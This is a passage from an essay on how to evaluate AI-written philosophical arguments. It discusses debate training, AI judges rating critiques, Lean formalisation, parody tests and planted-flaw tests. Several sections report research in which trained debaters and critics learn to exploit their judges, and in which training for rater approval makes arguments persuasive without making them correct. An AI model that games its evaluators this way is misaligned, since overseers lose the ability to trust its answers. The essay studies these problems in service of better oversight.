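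Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller models and easier mathematics. Accuracy rose during debate training, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than without a critic. But the critic learned to exploit the judge, which rejected more and more correct solutions. This error, missed recognition, is the opposite of the one that training without a critic tends to produce. Accuracy still continued to rise, apparently because a correct solution remained the best one to offer. Wells and colleagues present this as an illustration because they report a single run of each method and had put more work into the debate instructions than the comparison's.

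Both experiments show that debaters will exploit a judge if the rules let them, and that an opponent can still help the model that proposes answers. Kenton and colleagues think they got better results partly because their problems were hard enough to leave the model plenty to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, however, Guan and Hou trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate, the procedure meant to deal with arguments too long to refute. On long reading tasks with checkable answers, the models consistently failed to reason truthfully, and some learned to exploit the estimator.

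None of these experiments involved philosophy. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one when there is no objective answer.

### The case against training for plausibility

Some people who think about AI safety oppose training AI to give philosophical answers that people find plausible. Their argument is roughly:

1. Without an answer key, people judge an AI's philosophical competence largely by how plausible its arguments seem.
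2. Training for plausibility would make its arguments seem plausible whether or not it was competent.
3. So plausibility would no longer be evidence of competence.

They add that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies convincing, depending on which ideas they meet. The existence of separate philosophical traditions somewhat supports this. They prefer to train the AI in some other way that gives independent reason to expect it to be competent, and to use plausibility only to check for mistakes.

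The usual reply is that there is no other way to train an AI to do philosophy. An AI trained to imitate philosophers learns to reproduce what they found plausible, and testing its answers for consistency rewards one kind of plausibility. Human philosophers also develop the ideas that seem good to them. On this view, the problem arises when the writer is much more capable than the judge, a gap that hardly exists when people judge their own ideas. One alternative would be to train an AI on tasks where good philosophy happens to be useful, but nobody seems to know which tasks those are.

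Step 3 overstates the risk, because approval is evidence of a good argument as long as an evaluator credits good arguments more often than flawed ones. But training can remove that difference. In one of Wen and colleagues' settings, evaluators ended up misjudging questions with two possible answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, however, a reward model that had also learned from people's votes helped to raise accuracy by 23 points. The models now had the information needed to settle the question, so a better answer could earn a higher reward.

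The argument that training AI to please its judges hides its errors doesn't apply to every use of human feedback. Raters can usually check whether a quotation is accurate, whether a short inference is valid, or whether a model has found a planted flaw. Their approval mostly matches correctness in these cases, so training on it should produce real skill. The argument is strongest when raters judge a conclusion, or the overall quality of an argument with a disputed premise. It still applies, but less strongly, when raters have just heard the best available objection.

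It may be hard to confine training to the safe cases. Asking raters about logic instead of conclusions is not enough. Logic was a criterion when the Gemma model compared its own arguments, and the model still became more decisive without becoming wiser. Breaking an argument into steps is not always enough either. When Kenton and colleagues had their model write solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

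Training a chatbot to please raters on other subjects probably affects its philosophical arguments too. If persuasiveness carries over to new questions as easily as it did in mathematics, a chatbot that learned to please raters with travel advice and cover letters may also sound right about free will, even if no rater ever saw a philosophical argument. A plausible argument from that chatbot would then be weaker evidence of competence than an equally plausible one from a model not trained to please raters. Developers could keep some philosophical tests out of training, but if they release whichever model scores best on those tests, they will be selecting for plausibility again.

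## Can AI judges catch the flaws that people miss?

If training on approval makes an AI's mistakes harder for people to see, another AI might still find them. By 2026 the best models could rank philosophical objections in roughly the same order as experts. But nobody has shown that they find flaws that experts overlook. Some AI judges also credit bad objections much more readily than experts do, especially when another AI wrote them.

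### How experts rated objections

The best evidence comes from 951 critiques, about half of them written by AI models, that Cooper and colleagues rated. They gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. The two most important are centrality, which is how much of a text's case depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much the critique weakens the text's case. If a critique scores 0.5 on both, a reader who was certain of the text's conclusion should become only 75% confident.

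The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant padding, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality. Correctness and strength are scored separately because a critique can be entirely true without damaging its target, or can refute its target despite containing a false remark. Raters gave no credit for strength when a critique appealed to authority ("most philosophers reject dualism") or merely complained that the text "does not justify its claims".

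Rating a short text and critique took 5 to 15 minutes. To test how much experts agree, four raters separately scored the same 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. They were supposed to change a score only if they heard a good reason, not because they were outnumbered. Where they had disagreed widely, their final scores were usually within 0.3 of each other.

One of the three large disagreements that remained was about a critique of the view that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that the two are equally unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison. Most disagreements in the dataset, though, arose because people had interpreted the text or the critique differently.

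### Aunt Dahlia again

The better reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument was that its second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, is implicitly a moral claim. A tempting but weaker reply was that the first premise, that she believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought".

| | Tempting reply, three experts | Tempting reply, Claude Opus 4 | Better reply, three experts |
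|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The example of a nihilist, who thinks that nobody morally ought to do anything, shows why the tempting reply fails. The nihilist can accept the first premise, just as an atheist can accept that the pope believes in God. But a nihilist who accepts it has to reject the second premise, because Dahlia then has at least one belief that the nihilist considers false. So the moral commitment enters with the second premise, as the better reply says.

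Claude Opus 4 came close to identifying the flaw. It wrote that the first premise "describes what someone believes", which is why the reply fails, but then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

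A judge that credits a bad critique will tend to reject the argument being criticized. That does little harm here, because the derivation fails anyway. If the argument had been good, the same error would have kept the judge from recognizing that.

The better reply may not deserve quite as high a score either. Suppose that Dahlia is in a coma and has no beliefs. Then all of her beliefs are true, because there are no exceptions, by the same logic that caused the trouble with Gödel's empty property. If "all of Dahlia's beliefs are true" is a moral claim, then a medical fact implies a moral claim, and an "ought" follows from an "is". The logician Arthur Prior published a general version of this puzzle in 1960. A defender can reasonably answer that the second premise has moral content only when Dahlia has moral beliefs, as the first premise says she does, but the original reply didn't include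 this answer. If an AI judge had noticed the difficulty and scored the reply 0.7, its score would have counted as an error in the dataset.

### How closely models match the experts

Cooper and colleagues mainly measure whether a model ranks critiques of the same text in the right order. Suppose the experts scored two critiques 0.9 and 0.2. A model that ranks the worse one higher gets a penalty of 0.7, the difference between the two scores. A tie gets half that penalty, and the right order gets none. A model therefore gets a much larger penalty for ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one than for misordering two with similar scores.

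The average penalty for random scoring was 0.173 over 856 pairs. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090, but these differences are too small to establish which of the three is best. GPT-4o, at 0.146, was only slightly better than random, and two small models were no better than random. Within a company, newer and larger models generally did better. Cooper and colleagues had worried that they might not, because training a model to please users or to be safe could make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

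Extended reasoning helped much less than one might expect. In ten comparisons between similar models with and without it, the reasoning version did better six times, worse three times and the same once. Most of the differences were small. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

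A model that orders critiques well can still be a poor judge of whether to credit an argument, because it could rank every critique perfectly and still give the worst one 0.8. Cooper and colleagues' second measure compares the models' scores with the experts' scores, and it changes some of the models' rankings. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was no better than random at ordering critiques, but its scores were slightly closer to the experts' than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was well above average at ordering them. Neither measure gives a false-positive rate, which depends on the score at which an evaluator decides to credit an argument.

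On this second measure, GPT-5 did not yet match the ratings of Emery Cooper, the main rater, as closely as her colleague Caspar Oesterheld did. On the critiques that both people rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Cooper and Oesterheld have worked together on the project, so other philosophers might agree with her less than he does.

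A model could also score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument. AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. The human raters didn't see the source of a critique, but they say it was often obvious when an AI had written one.

### Results from 2026

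The dataset has since grown to 560 texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. In August, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests. One has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. The other checks whether a model's judgments are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The critique ratings make up 60% of the combined score.

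Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6 out of 100. The researchers estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings are too noisy for any model to predict perfectly. Top scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. If that continues, the best models will reach the maximum by around the summer of 2027. They are already close to the maximum on the decision theory questions, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

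Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score for rating critiques is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85. Adding 0.2 to all of a model's ratings wouldn't change the correlation, so even a model at the ceiling could be far too generous.

### Too generous to other AIs

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes an experiment with the same dataset, reports how often Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, gave at least 0.9 to critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It did so for 29% of the 58 of those critiques written by AI models and 10% of the 42 written by people. It gave the AI-written ones an average of 0.72.

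The model may have mistaken fluency or confidence for quality, but the researchers point out that the way critiques were selected could also explain the result. Cooper and colleagues chose some AI-written critiques because the best AI judges disagreed about them or had wrongly rated them highly, so the bad critiques in the dataset are more likely than average to fool an AI.

That makes the 29% too high as an estimate for AI writing in general, but it may be closer to what an editor would face. Someone who asks one chatbot to write an argument and another to check it will probably submit a version that the second chatbot approved. The editor's AI judge then receives only arguments that have already passed a similar test.

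Training Qwen on a few hundred expert ratings fixed much of the problem. Afterwards, it gave none of these bad critiques 0.9 or more. It also got better at ranking critiques, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, so it was not simply giving lower scores. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, which shows that Qwen had not just memorised phrases. However, the researchers warn that a model trained to satisfy this judge would probably find ways to exploit it.

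An AI judge was similarly generous in an experiment on definitions. Philosophers often test a definition by looking for counterexamples. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, a critic may point out that the pope is unmarried but hardly a bachelor. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one copy of a model produced counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts while another copy repaired the definitions. The AI judge accepted roughly twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did.

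If the judge accepted twice as many counterexamples as the experts did, then the experts rejected at least half of those it accepted, even if it accepted every one they liked. The judge and the experts still agreed moderately well about individual counterexamples, which shows that a judge can be fairly good at telling better counterexamples from worse ones and still accept too many. More rounds of criticism and repair made the definitions longer but no more accurate.

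### Two less encouraging studies

Other researchers have found much weaker agreement between models and people. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators and four AI models assessed 51 debates, most of them between a person and an AI. They judged, for example, whether a speaker had given reasons and whether those reasons supported the claim. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators averaged 0.86 with one another, while no model averaged more than about 0.3 with the annotators.

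These models often reported that a speaker had given no reasons when people thought the speaker had, so they were not simply lenient. But they picked the second debater, which was an AI, as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for people. They may have preferred the AI's arguments, or they may have favored whoever spoke second, as another AI judge did in the debates about moral questions. The annotators agreed only moderately about who had won (0.41), so their verdicts were not a very firm standard for judging the models.

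All four models are now old, and each had to extract the arguments from a long transcript before judging them. Cooper and colleagues gave models an easier task, with a single critique and a detailed explanation of each score. An editor's task with a 30-page paper is closer to working from the long transcript. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, a preliminary test from 2026, twelve models had to recover the premises and conclusions of moral arguments. They scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1, though the AI that graded them agreed only moderately with a human grader.

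*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on nearly 14,000 pairs of short arguments. The models judged which argument in each pair was better in logic, in rhetoric and in helping to resolve the disagreement, and they could also answer "tie". The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, agreed with people 52.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have matched people's answers about 47% of the time.

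The models' rankings matched each other much more closely than they matched the human ranking. The rankings from Llama and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, each had a correlation of about 0.47 with the human ranking, but 0.83 with each other. If the human ranking were perfect and the two models' errors were independent, the expected correlation between the models would be only about 0.22. The models may therefore share many mistakes. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the human ranking may have been unreliable, and two accurate models could also agree with each other more than with an unreliable human ranking.

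### Considerations that philosophers left out

The most favourable evidence concerns moral dilemmas. For the MoReBench test, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and leading models' answers typically earned 60% to 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair because a good answer doesn't have to mention every point. They instead had the models write the lists, as the philosophers had done.

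Lists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the points the philosophers had listed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. For example, the models were much more likely to mention deception, dignity and shame, while the philosophers more often mentioned effects on someone's career or reputation.

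Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule against being too specific. When they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score for answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results make it hard to maintain that the models lack moral knowledge, but it is less clear whether the models show good judgment. Llama 3.2 3B, tiny by current standards, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are surprisingly good at this or the test is too easy to distinguish good models from mediocre ones. AI models also decided which points matched and what counted as a fair rewording, so any blind spots they share could have affected the results. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical advice or how to frame the problem, which Zhu and Lazar admit some philosophers would not count as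 moral considerations.

The extra points are still the most interesting part for an evaluator, because an argument often fails by leaving something out, and a model that lists many considerations may include one that an expert would overlook. But a list doesn't show whether an omission matters or whether a conclusion follows. In the argument about old promises, a model could list trust, autonomy and the interests of the person who received the promise without pointing out that the meaning of "person" has changed.

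### Agreeing with experts and improving on them

All these studies score AI judges by how closely they agree with people, so they can't show that an AI catches flaws people miss. A model that spotted a flaw the experts had missed would score lower than one that copied their judgments perfectly, oversights included.

Suppose a philosopher and an AI judge each catch 80 of 100 flawed arguments. The AI adds nothing if it catches the same 80 as the philosopher, but together they catch all 100 if its 80 include the 20 the philosopher missed. The AI's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so an editor needs to know how many of those 20 it catches.

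Automated tools have done this at least once, when Leo-II found the contradiction that specialists had missed in Gödel's axioms. But it worked from a formal proof, and anyone with the training could check what it found. For ordinary philosophical prose, an experiment might go like this:

1. Several experts study a set of new arguments, and the researchers keep those that all of the experts credit.
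2. AI judges and a fresh group of experts look for faults in them. Each has to identify a particular step and say what is wrong with it.
3. An editor rewrites all the alleged faults in one style, so that nobody can tell who found them.
4. The original experts read each allegation together with the best available defence of the argument, and decide whether they accept it.
5. The researchers count how many accepted faults the AI judges found, how many false alarms they raised, and how much of the experts' time those took.

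The experiment would also need a group of experts who only look at the arguments again, because a second look helps by itself. In Cooper and colleagues' agreement test, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and double-checking reduced this to 0.077. (Her own ratings count towards that average, which makes both differences slightly smaller.) She could see the best AI judges' ratings while she checked, but found they helped very little compared with the checking itself. This is one person's impression from 2025, when the models were weaker, but it is the closest thing to a direct answer so far.

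### When a second AI is worth adding

An AI judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from both the AI that wrote the argument and the people who read it. Choosing a judge from a different company is sensible but doesn't guarantee this, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes on exams. Agreement between two AI judges also doesn't prove that their mistakes differ in this way.

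In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert asked nine models to defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas against critical questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mark the defences. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, compared with about 70% expected if each had failed the same share of defences at random. People settled the 352 cases where the judges differed, but nobody reviewed the cases where they agreed, so a flaw that both judges missed would have gone undetected.

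The judges don't seem to have favoured defences written by their own models. Claude's defences failed more often than any other model's, and Claude marked them about as harshly as GPT-5.4 did. But both judges may have been biased against qualified claims. The defences they marked down for giving too little support used words like "might" and "could" about 50% more often than the others. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their marking scheme records when a model narrows its claim but not whether it was right to do so. Many philosophical arguments fail because they claim too much, and a judge that marks down qualifications would encourage authors to leave that flaw in.

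Qwen's error rates give a rough idea of how much it could matter that a judge makes more mistakes on AI writing. The lenient human reader described earlier credited 230 arguments, of which 40 were good. Suppose an AI judge then reviews those 230 and credits 60% of the good ones, an invented figure. If it also credits 10% of the flawed ones, which is Qwen's error rate for human writing, 56% of the arguments that pass both reviews are good. If it credits 29% of the flawed ones, which is Qwen's error rate for AI writing, only 30% of those that pass are good. These results assume that the AI judge's mistakes are independent of the human reader's. The share of good arguments would be lower in each case if the same polished prose had impressed both reviewers.

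An AI judge's objection can be more useful than its approval because a person can check it. When Claude Opus 4 gave the tempting reply 0.9, the score offered readers nothing to check, but the explanation identified the premise that supposedly contained an "ought". A reader who knows the difference between holding a belief and reporting one can dismiss that explanation in a minute. If it had been right, the reader could have confirmed it almost as quickly, without having to trust the judge.

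## Which checks reduce false recognition, and what do they cost?

A person can quickly check an objection that names the faulty step. The argument itself must be just as precise to be formalised, or translated into a language exact enough for a computer to test. Formalisation has a better record than any other check, though most of that record comes from mathematics.

### Translating an argument for a computer

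For a philosophical argument, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write the premises and the conclusion as separate sentences, including any premises the author left out.
2. Translate them into a formal language, using a different symbol for each meaning of a word.
3. Ask someone else whether the translation matches what the author meant.
4. Use a proof checker to test whether the conclusion follows, and a model finder to test whether all the premises could be true together.
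5. Judge the translated premises.

Step 4 catches invalid inferences and contradictory premises like Gödel's. It doesn't test whether any premise is true, and it misses a double meaning if the translator repeats the author's mistake. In the argument about old promises, the conclusion follows if the translator uses one symbol for "person" throughout, but not if the translator uses two.

An author can also get any argument past a proof checker by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". This moves any flaw in the inference into the new premise. Reviewers for Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of formal mathematics, are instructed to look for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which describes this trick well. The added premise can still help, because readers can see it and ask why anyone should believe it.

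### What a proof checker certifies in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is far too long for any human to check. Alpöge wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step.

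The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the library's statement of the hypothesis is correct, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The maintainers used several checkers because a single one may have a bug that lets a false proof through, as Lean's once did.

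A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless translator might write "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. The result looks right but is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

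*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Philosophers could likewise agree on a formal translation of a conclusion before anyone offers an argument for it, though this is a proposal rather than an established practice.

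Even in mathematics, a Lean certificate may cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code states only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

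Code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written solution to a famous problem about fluids with the Lean version. At one point the two split the same expression differently, and the written proof then relies on a published result that the Lean proof doesn't use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the code contains a solution. So the theorem is proved, but the checker has not verified the written argument. In philosophy, that would be a serious gap, because readers usually want to know whether the written argument works.

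### Disputed premises and disputed translations

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that an independent check at MIT found that the main theorems in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Few people dispute those axioms, but a philosophical argument has premises of its own, and those are usually what people disagree about.

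They may also disagree about the translation. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that one mathematical statement can have several correct translations and that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty. In philosophy, choosing a translation can amount to taking a side. Moore would translate "desirable" differently from Mill's defenders, and a proof checker can't determine which translation matches what Mill meant.

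*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) proposes using a computer to help choose how to translate an argument into formal logic. People try several translations of each sentence, test whether the whole argument is valid, and revise the translations based on the result. This makes it less likely that a clumsy translation will make a good argument look invalid. However, it also favours readings on which the argument works, so somebody still has to check whether the author meant them. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) describes applying such tools to versions of Gödel's proof and argues that there are realistic prospects for using them on everyday arguments too.

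AI can now do much of the translating, which saves work but may lose part of the benefit. *Thinking Machines* (2025) warns that automatic translation could let people skip the thinking needed to decide how an argument breaks into steps and which commitments it needs. A philosopher who translates by hand may notice that "person" needs two symbols, but may miss this when given a finished file that has already passed the check.

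Requiring arguments to be formalised most disadvantages new ideas that don't yet have precise definitions. In 1734, for example, Berkeley attacked the calculus because its users treated infinitely small quantities as nonzero in one step and zero in the next. He was right that the calculus lacked rigour, which mathematicians didn't supply until the nineteenth century. Anyone who had refused to credit the calculus until then would have missed one of the most useful ideas in science.

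### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system that combines formalisation with more ordinary philosophical work. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) calls the aim "philosophy on demand", available quickly enough to inform decisions such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give a research system that helped design its own tests.

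The working prototype coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. For each argument, it stores the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. This "support claim" can have its own evidence and objections. The prototype also keeps rival readings of a source and separates what an author argued from later improvements. It checks formalised arguments in Lean and includes tools for estimating probabilities.

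Fixing one part of an argument can move the weakness to another part. Storing the support claim separately is a good way to address this, because it lets critics challenge a weak inference directly. It also allows for the many good philosophical arguments that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

The system also keeps its work for later inquiries to build on, which could spread mistakes. If an answer needs ten stored arguments and each independently has a 95% chance of holding up, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Recording which arguments depend on which would help people trace the errors a flaw caused, but only once someone has found the flaw.

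Clay says the prototype already processes about 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day. He is asking philosophers to help decide what would count as success for such a system, so for now Pensatura is best seen as a promising design. Justin Weinberg, who introduced the post, doubts that the point of philosophy is to supply answers.

### Parody and its limits

A critic can test an argument by parody without any software. The critic writes out the argument's form with blanks for its subject, then fills the blanks so that the premises stay about as credible but the conclusion becomes absurd. The author can reply by naming a difference between the two cases, and the critic then has to check whether the original argument relies on that difference. The trouble with Anselm's reply to Gaunilo was that his original argument didn't rely on the difference he named.

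A successful parody shows that an argument's form is invalid or that the argument needs a premise that doesn't hold in general, but not that the conclusion is false. It also tends to miss false premises about the original subject, because it replaces that subject. For example, a parody about teapots won't reveal that an argument about octopuses gets their anatomy wrong.

Failing to find a parody is weak evidence that an argument is good, since the critic may not have thought of one. An AI system can make up for that by writing hundreds, but more attempts also make a false refutation more likely. If a sound argument faces 100 bad parodies, each with an independent 2% chance of fooling the evaluator, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Someone determined to reject an argument can present only the parody that worked, just as an author can present only the argument that survived, so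 it matters how many parodies the critic tried.

A conclusion that seems absurd may also turn out to be right. In 1792, the year Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Thomas Taylor replied with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He wanted readers to reject her reasoning because it would give rights to animals too. Many philosophers now think that animals have rights. A reader in 1792 who trusted the parody would have rejected a good but unfamiliar argument for women's rights, and perhaps overlooked one for animal rights.

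### Asking for the opposite conclusion

In a reversal test, the evaluator asks the system that wrote an argument to write an equally strong case against its conclusion. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator should word both requests the same way, ask for the same length, use separate conversations, and read the two cases in random order.

If the system's arguments for and against a position seem equally convincing, the evaluator has learned that it can make either side sound good, so its ability to argue convincingly for one side is little evidence for that side. The first argument may still be good. For example, there are serious arguments for and against free will, and a competent system should be able to write both.

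If the opposite case is much weaker, that is some evidence for the original conclusion. It could also mean that the system's training discouraged one of the two answers, or that its training data contained more good writing on one side. A lopsided result is also to be expected for a sweeping claim such as "Every promise binds forever", which is easy to argue against because one exception is enough.

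In Carro and colleagues' experiments on moral questions, when a model argued both for and against its own view, an AI judge tended to rate the case against that view more highly. Reversal is therefore better for correcting an evaluator's confidence than for deciding which arguments to reject.

### Two checks on an orbiting planet

Davis Vanguard's *Meditations* (2026), an opinion column, attacks an essay on "cosmic agency" that Claude wrote with a human collaborator. One of the quoted passages amounts to this:

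1. Agency is the capacity to maintain a boundary, model an environment and act to preserve order against entropy.
2. A planet maintains its orbit.
3. So a planet expresses agency.

The columnist calls the conclusion nonsense but says it follows if one accepts the definition. Formalising the argument shows that it doesn't follow, because premise 1 sets three conditions and premise 2 mentions none of them. A model finder could generate a counterexample with one planet that maintains its orbit and models nothing. In that world, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Even a hostile reader credited a bad inference, probably because he was busy objecting to the definition.

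A defender can make the argument valid by adding that whatever maintains an orbit also meets the three conditions. But this new premise is hard to believe, since a planet does not seem to model anything. The defender might say that a planet "models" the sun because its path depends on the sun's gravity, but then a falling stone also models the ground, and "agency" no longer means anything remarkable. The column quotes only parts of the essay, so the rest may contain a better defence.

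A parody exposes the flaw faster than a formal version of the argument does. For example, one could argue that a doctor can examine patients, diagnose them and act to restore their health, and a hot bath restores an aching back, so a hot bath is a doctor. The parody makes it obvious that something can do one part of a job without doing the rest, but it doesn't supply the missing premise, as the formal version does.

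Suppose reviewers apply formalisation and then parody to the 230 arguments that the lenient evaluator credited, of which 40 were good and 190 flawed. All the rates here are invented. Of the flawed arguments, 80 contain a bad inference and 110 have only a doubtful premise. Formalisation exposes 60 of the bad inferences, but bad translations cause reviewers to reject 4 good arguments. Parody then exposes half of the 130 remaining flawed arguments and leads reviewers to reject another 4 good ones.

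The table also shows two harsher policies. One is to reject every non-deductive argument, assuming that half of the good arguments and half of the flawed ones are non-deductive. The other is to reject an argument whenever the system can write an equally convincing case for the opposite view, assuming that it can do so for 70% of good arguments and 70% of flawed ones.

| Further check on the 230 arguments | Good credited | Flawed credited | Share that holds up | Good missed (of the original 50) |
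|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| Formalisation | 36 | 130 | 22% | 14 |
| Formalisation, then parody | 32 | 65 | 33% | 18 |
| Formalisation, rejecting all non-deductive arguments | 18 | 65 | 22% | 32 |
| Rejection after a successful reversal | 12 | 57 | 17% | 38 |

Using both checks nearly doubles the share of credited arguments that hold up, though two thirds of credited arguments are still flawed. Rejecting non-deductive arguments gives the same 22% share as ordinary formalisation but loses half of the good arguments that formalisation would have kept. Rejecting arguments after a reversal loses even more good arguments without raising the share that hold up, because on these assumptions it removes good and flawed arguments at the same rate.

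### Planting known flaws

Real rates would have to come from something like a planted-flaw test, which mixes arguments with known flaws into an evaluator's ordinary workload. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-ray display. For philosophy, the design could be:

1. Collect new arguments with known flaws, along with others that experts think hold up.
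2. Rewrite them all in the same style and remove any sign of who wrote them.
3. Mix them with real submissions, without telling the evaluator which are which.
4. Record how many of each kind the evaluator credits, and whether the evaluator's stated reason for rejecting a flawed one identifies the actual flaw.

The test includes good arguments to identify evaluators who reject too much. Some should be unfamiliar, such as plain rewordings of obscure arguments that philosophers first ignored and later accepted. Otherwise the test could reward evaluators for distrusting anything new.

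A small test puts only a loose upper bound on an evaluator's false-positive rate. Suppose an evaluator credits none of 20 flawed arguments. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 14%. It can't distinguish a rate of 14% from one of 2%. With the usual base rate of 5% and hit rate of 80%, only 23% of credited arguments would hold up if the false-positive rate were 14%, compared with 68% if it were 2%.

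To rule out false recognition rates above 2%, the evaluator would have to reject 149 flawed arguments in a row. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and at that pace 149 arguments would take between 12 and 37 hours. An AI judge or a panel that shares the work could reasonably do this, but a journal could not ask it of one referee.

Someone also has to confirm that the planted flaws are real. If 2 of the 20 "flawed" arguments hold up, an evaluator who judges all 20 correctly will seem to have a false-positive rate of 10%. One remedy is to damage good arguments deliberately, for example by changing "probably" to "certainly" or by deleting a clause from a formal definition, such as the one Scott added to repair Gödel's. A proof checker can sometimes confirm the damage. This works best for bad inferences, but readers also need help with doubtful premises.

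Experts could hear the best defence of each argument, then rate it and discuss their disagreements as Cooper and colleagues did. Arguments that still divide the experts should not count towards the score, although excluding them makes the test easier than real refereeing. Any flaws the panel misses will also go uncounted, so the resulting false-positive rate is likely to be too low.

The forecasting question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* proposed a related design, which would mix an AI-generated idea with ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and summarise them all so that judges could not easily tell which came from the AI. This would test whether the idea is interesting, not whether it is right, but the same method could disguise arguments with planted flaws.

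### Verdicts before discussion

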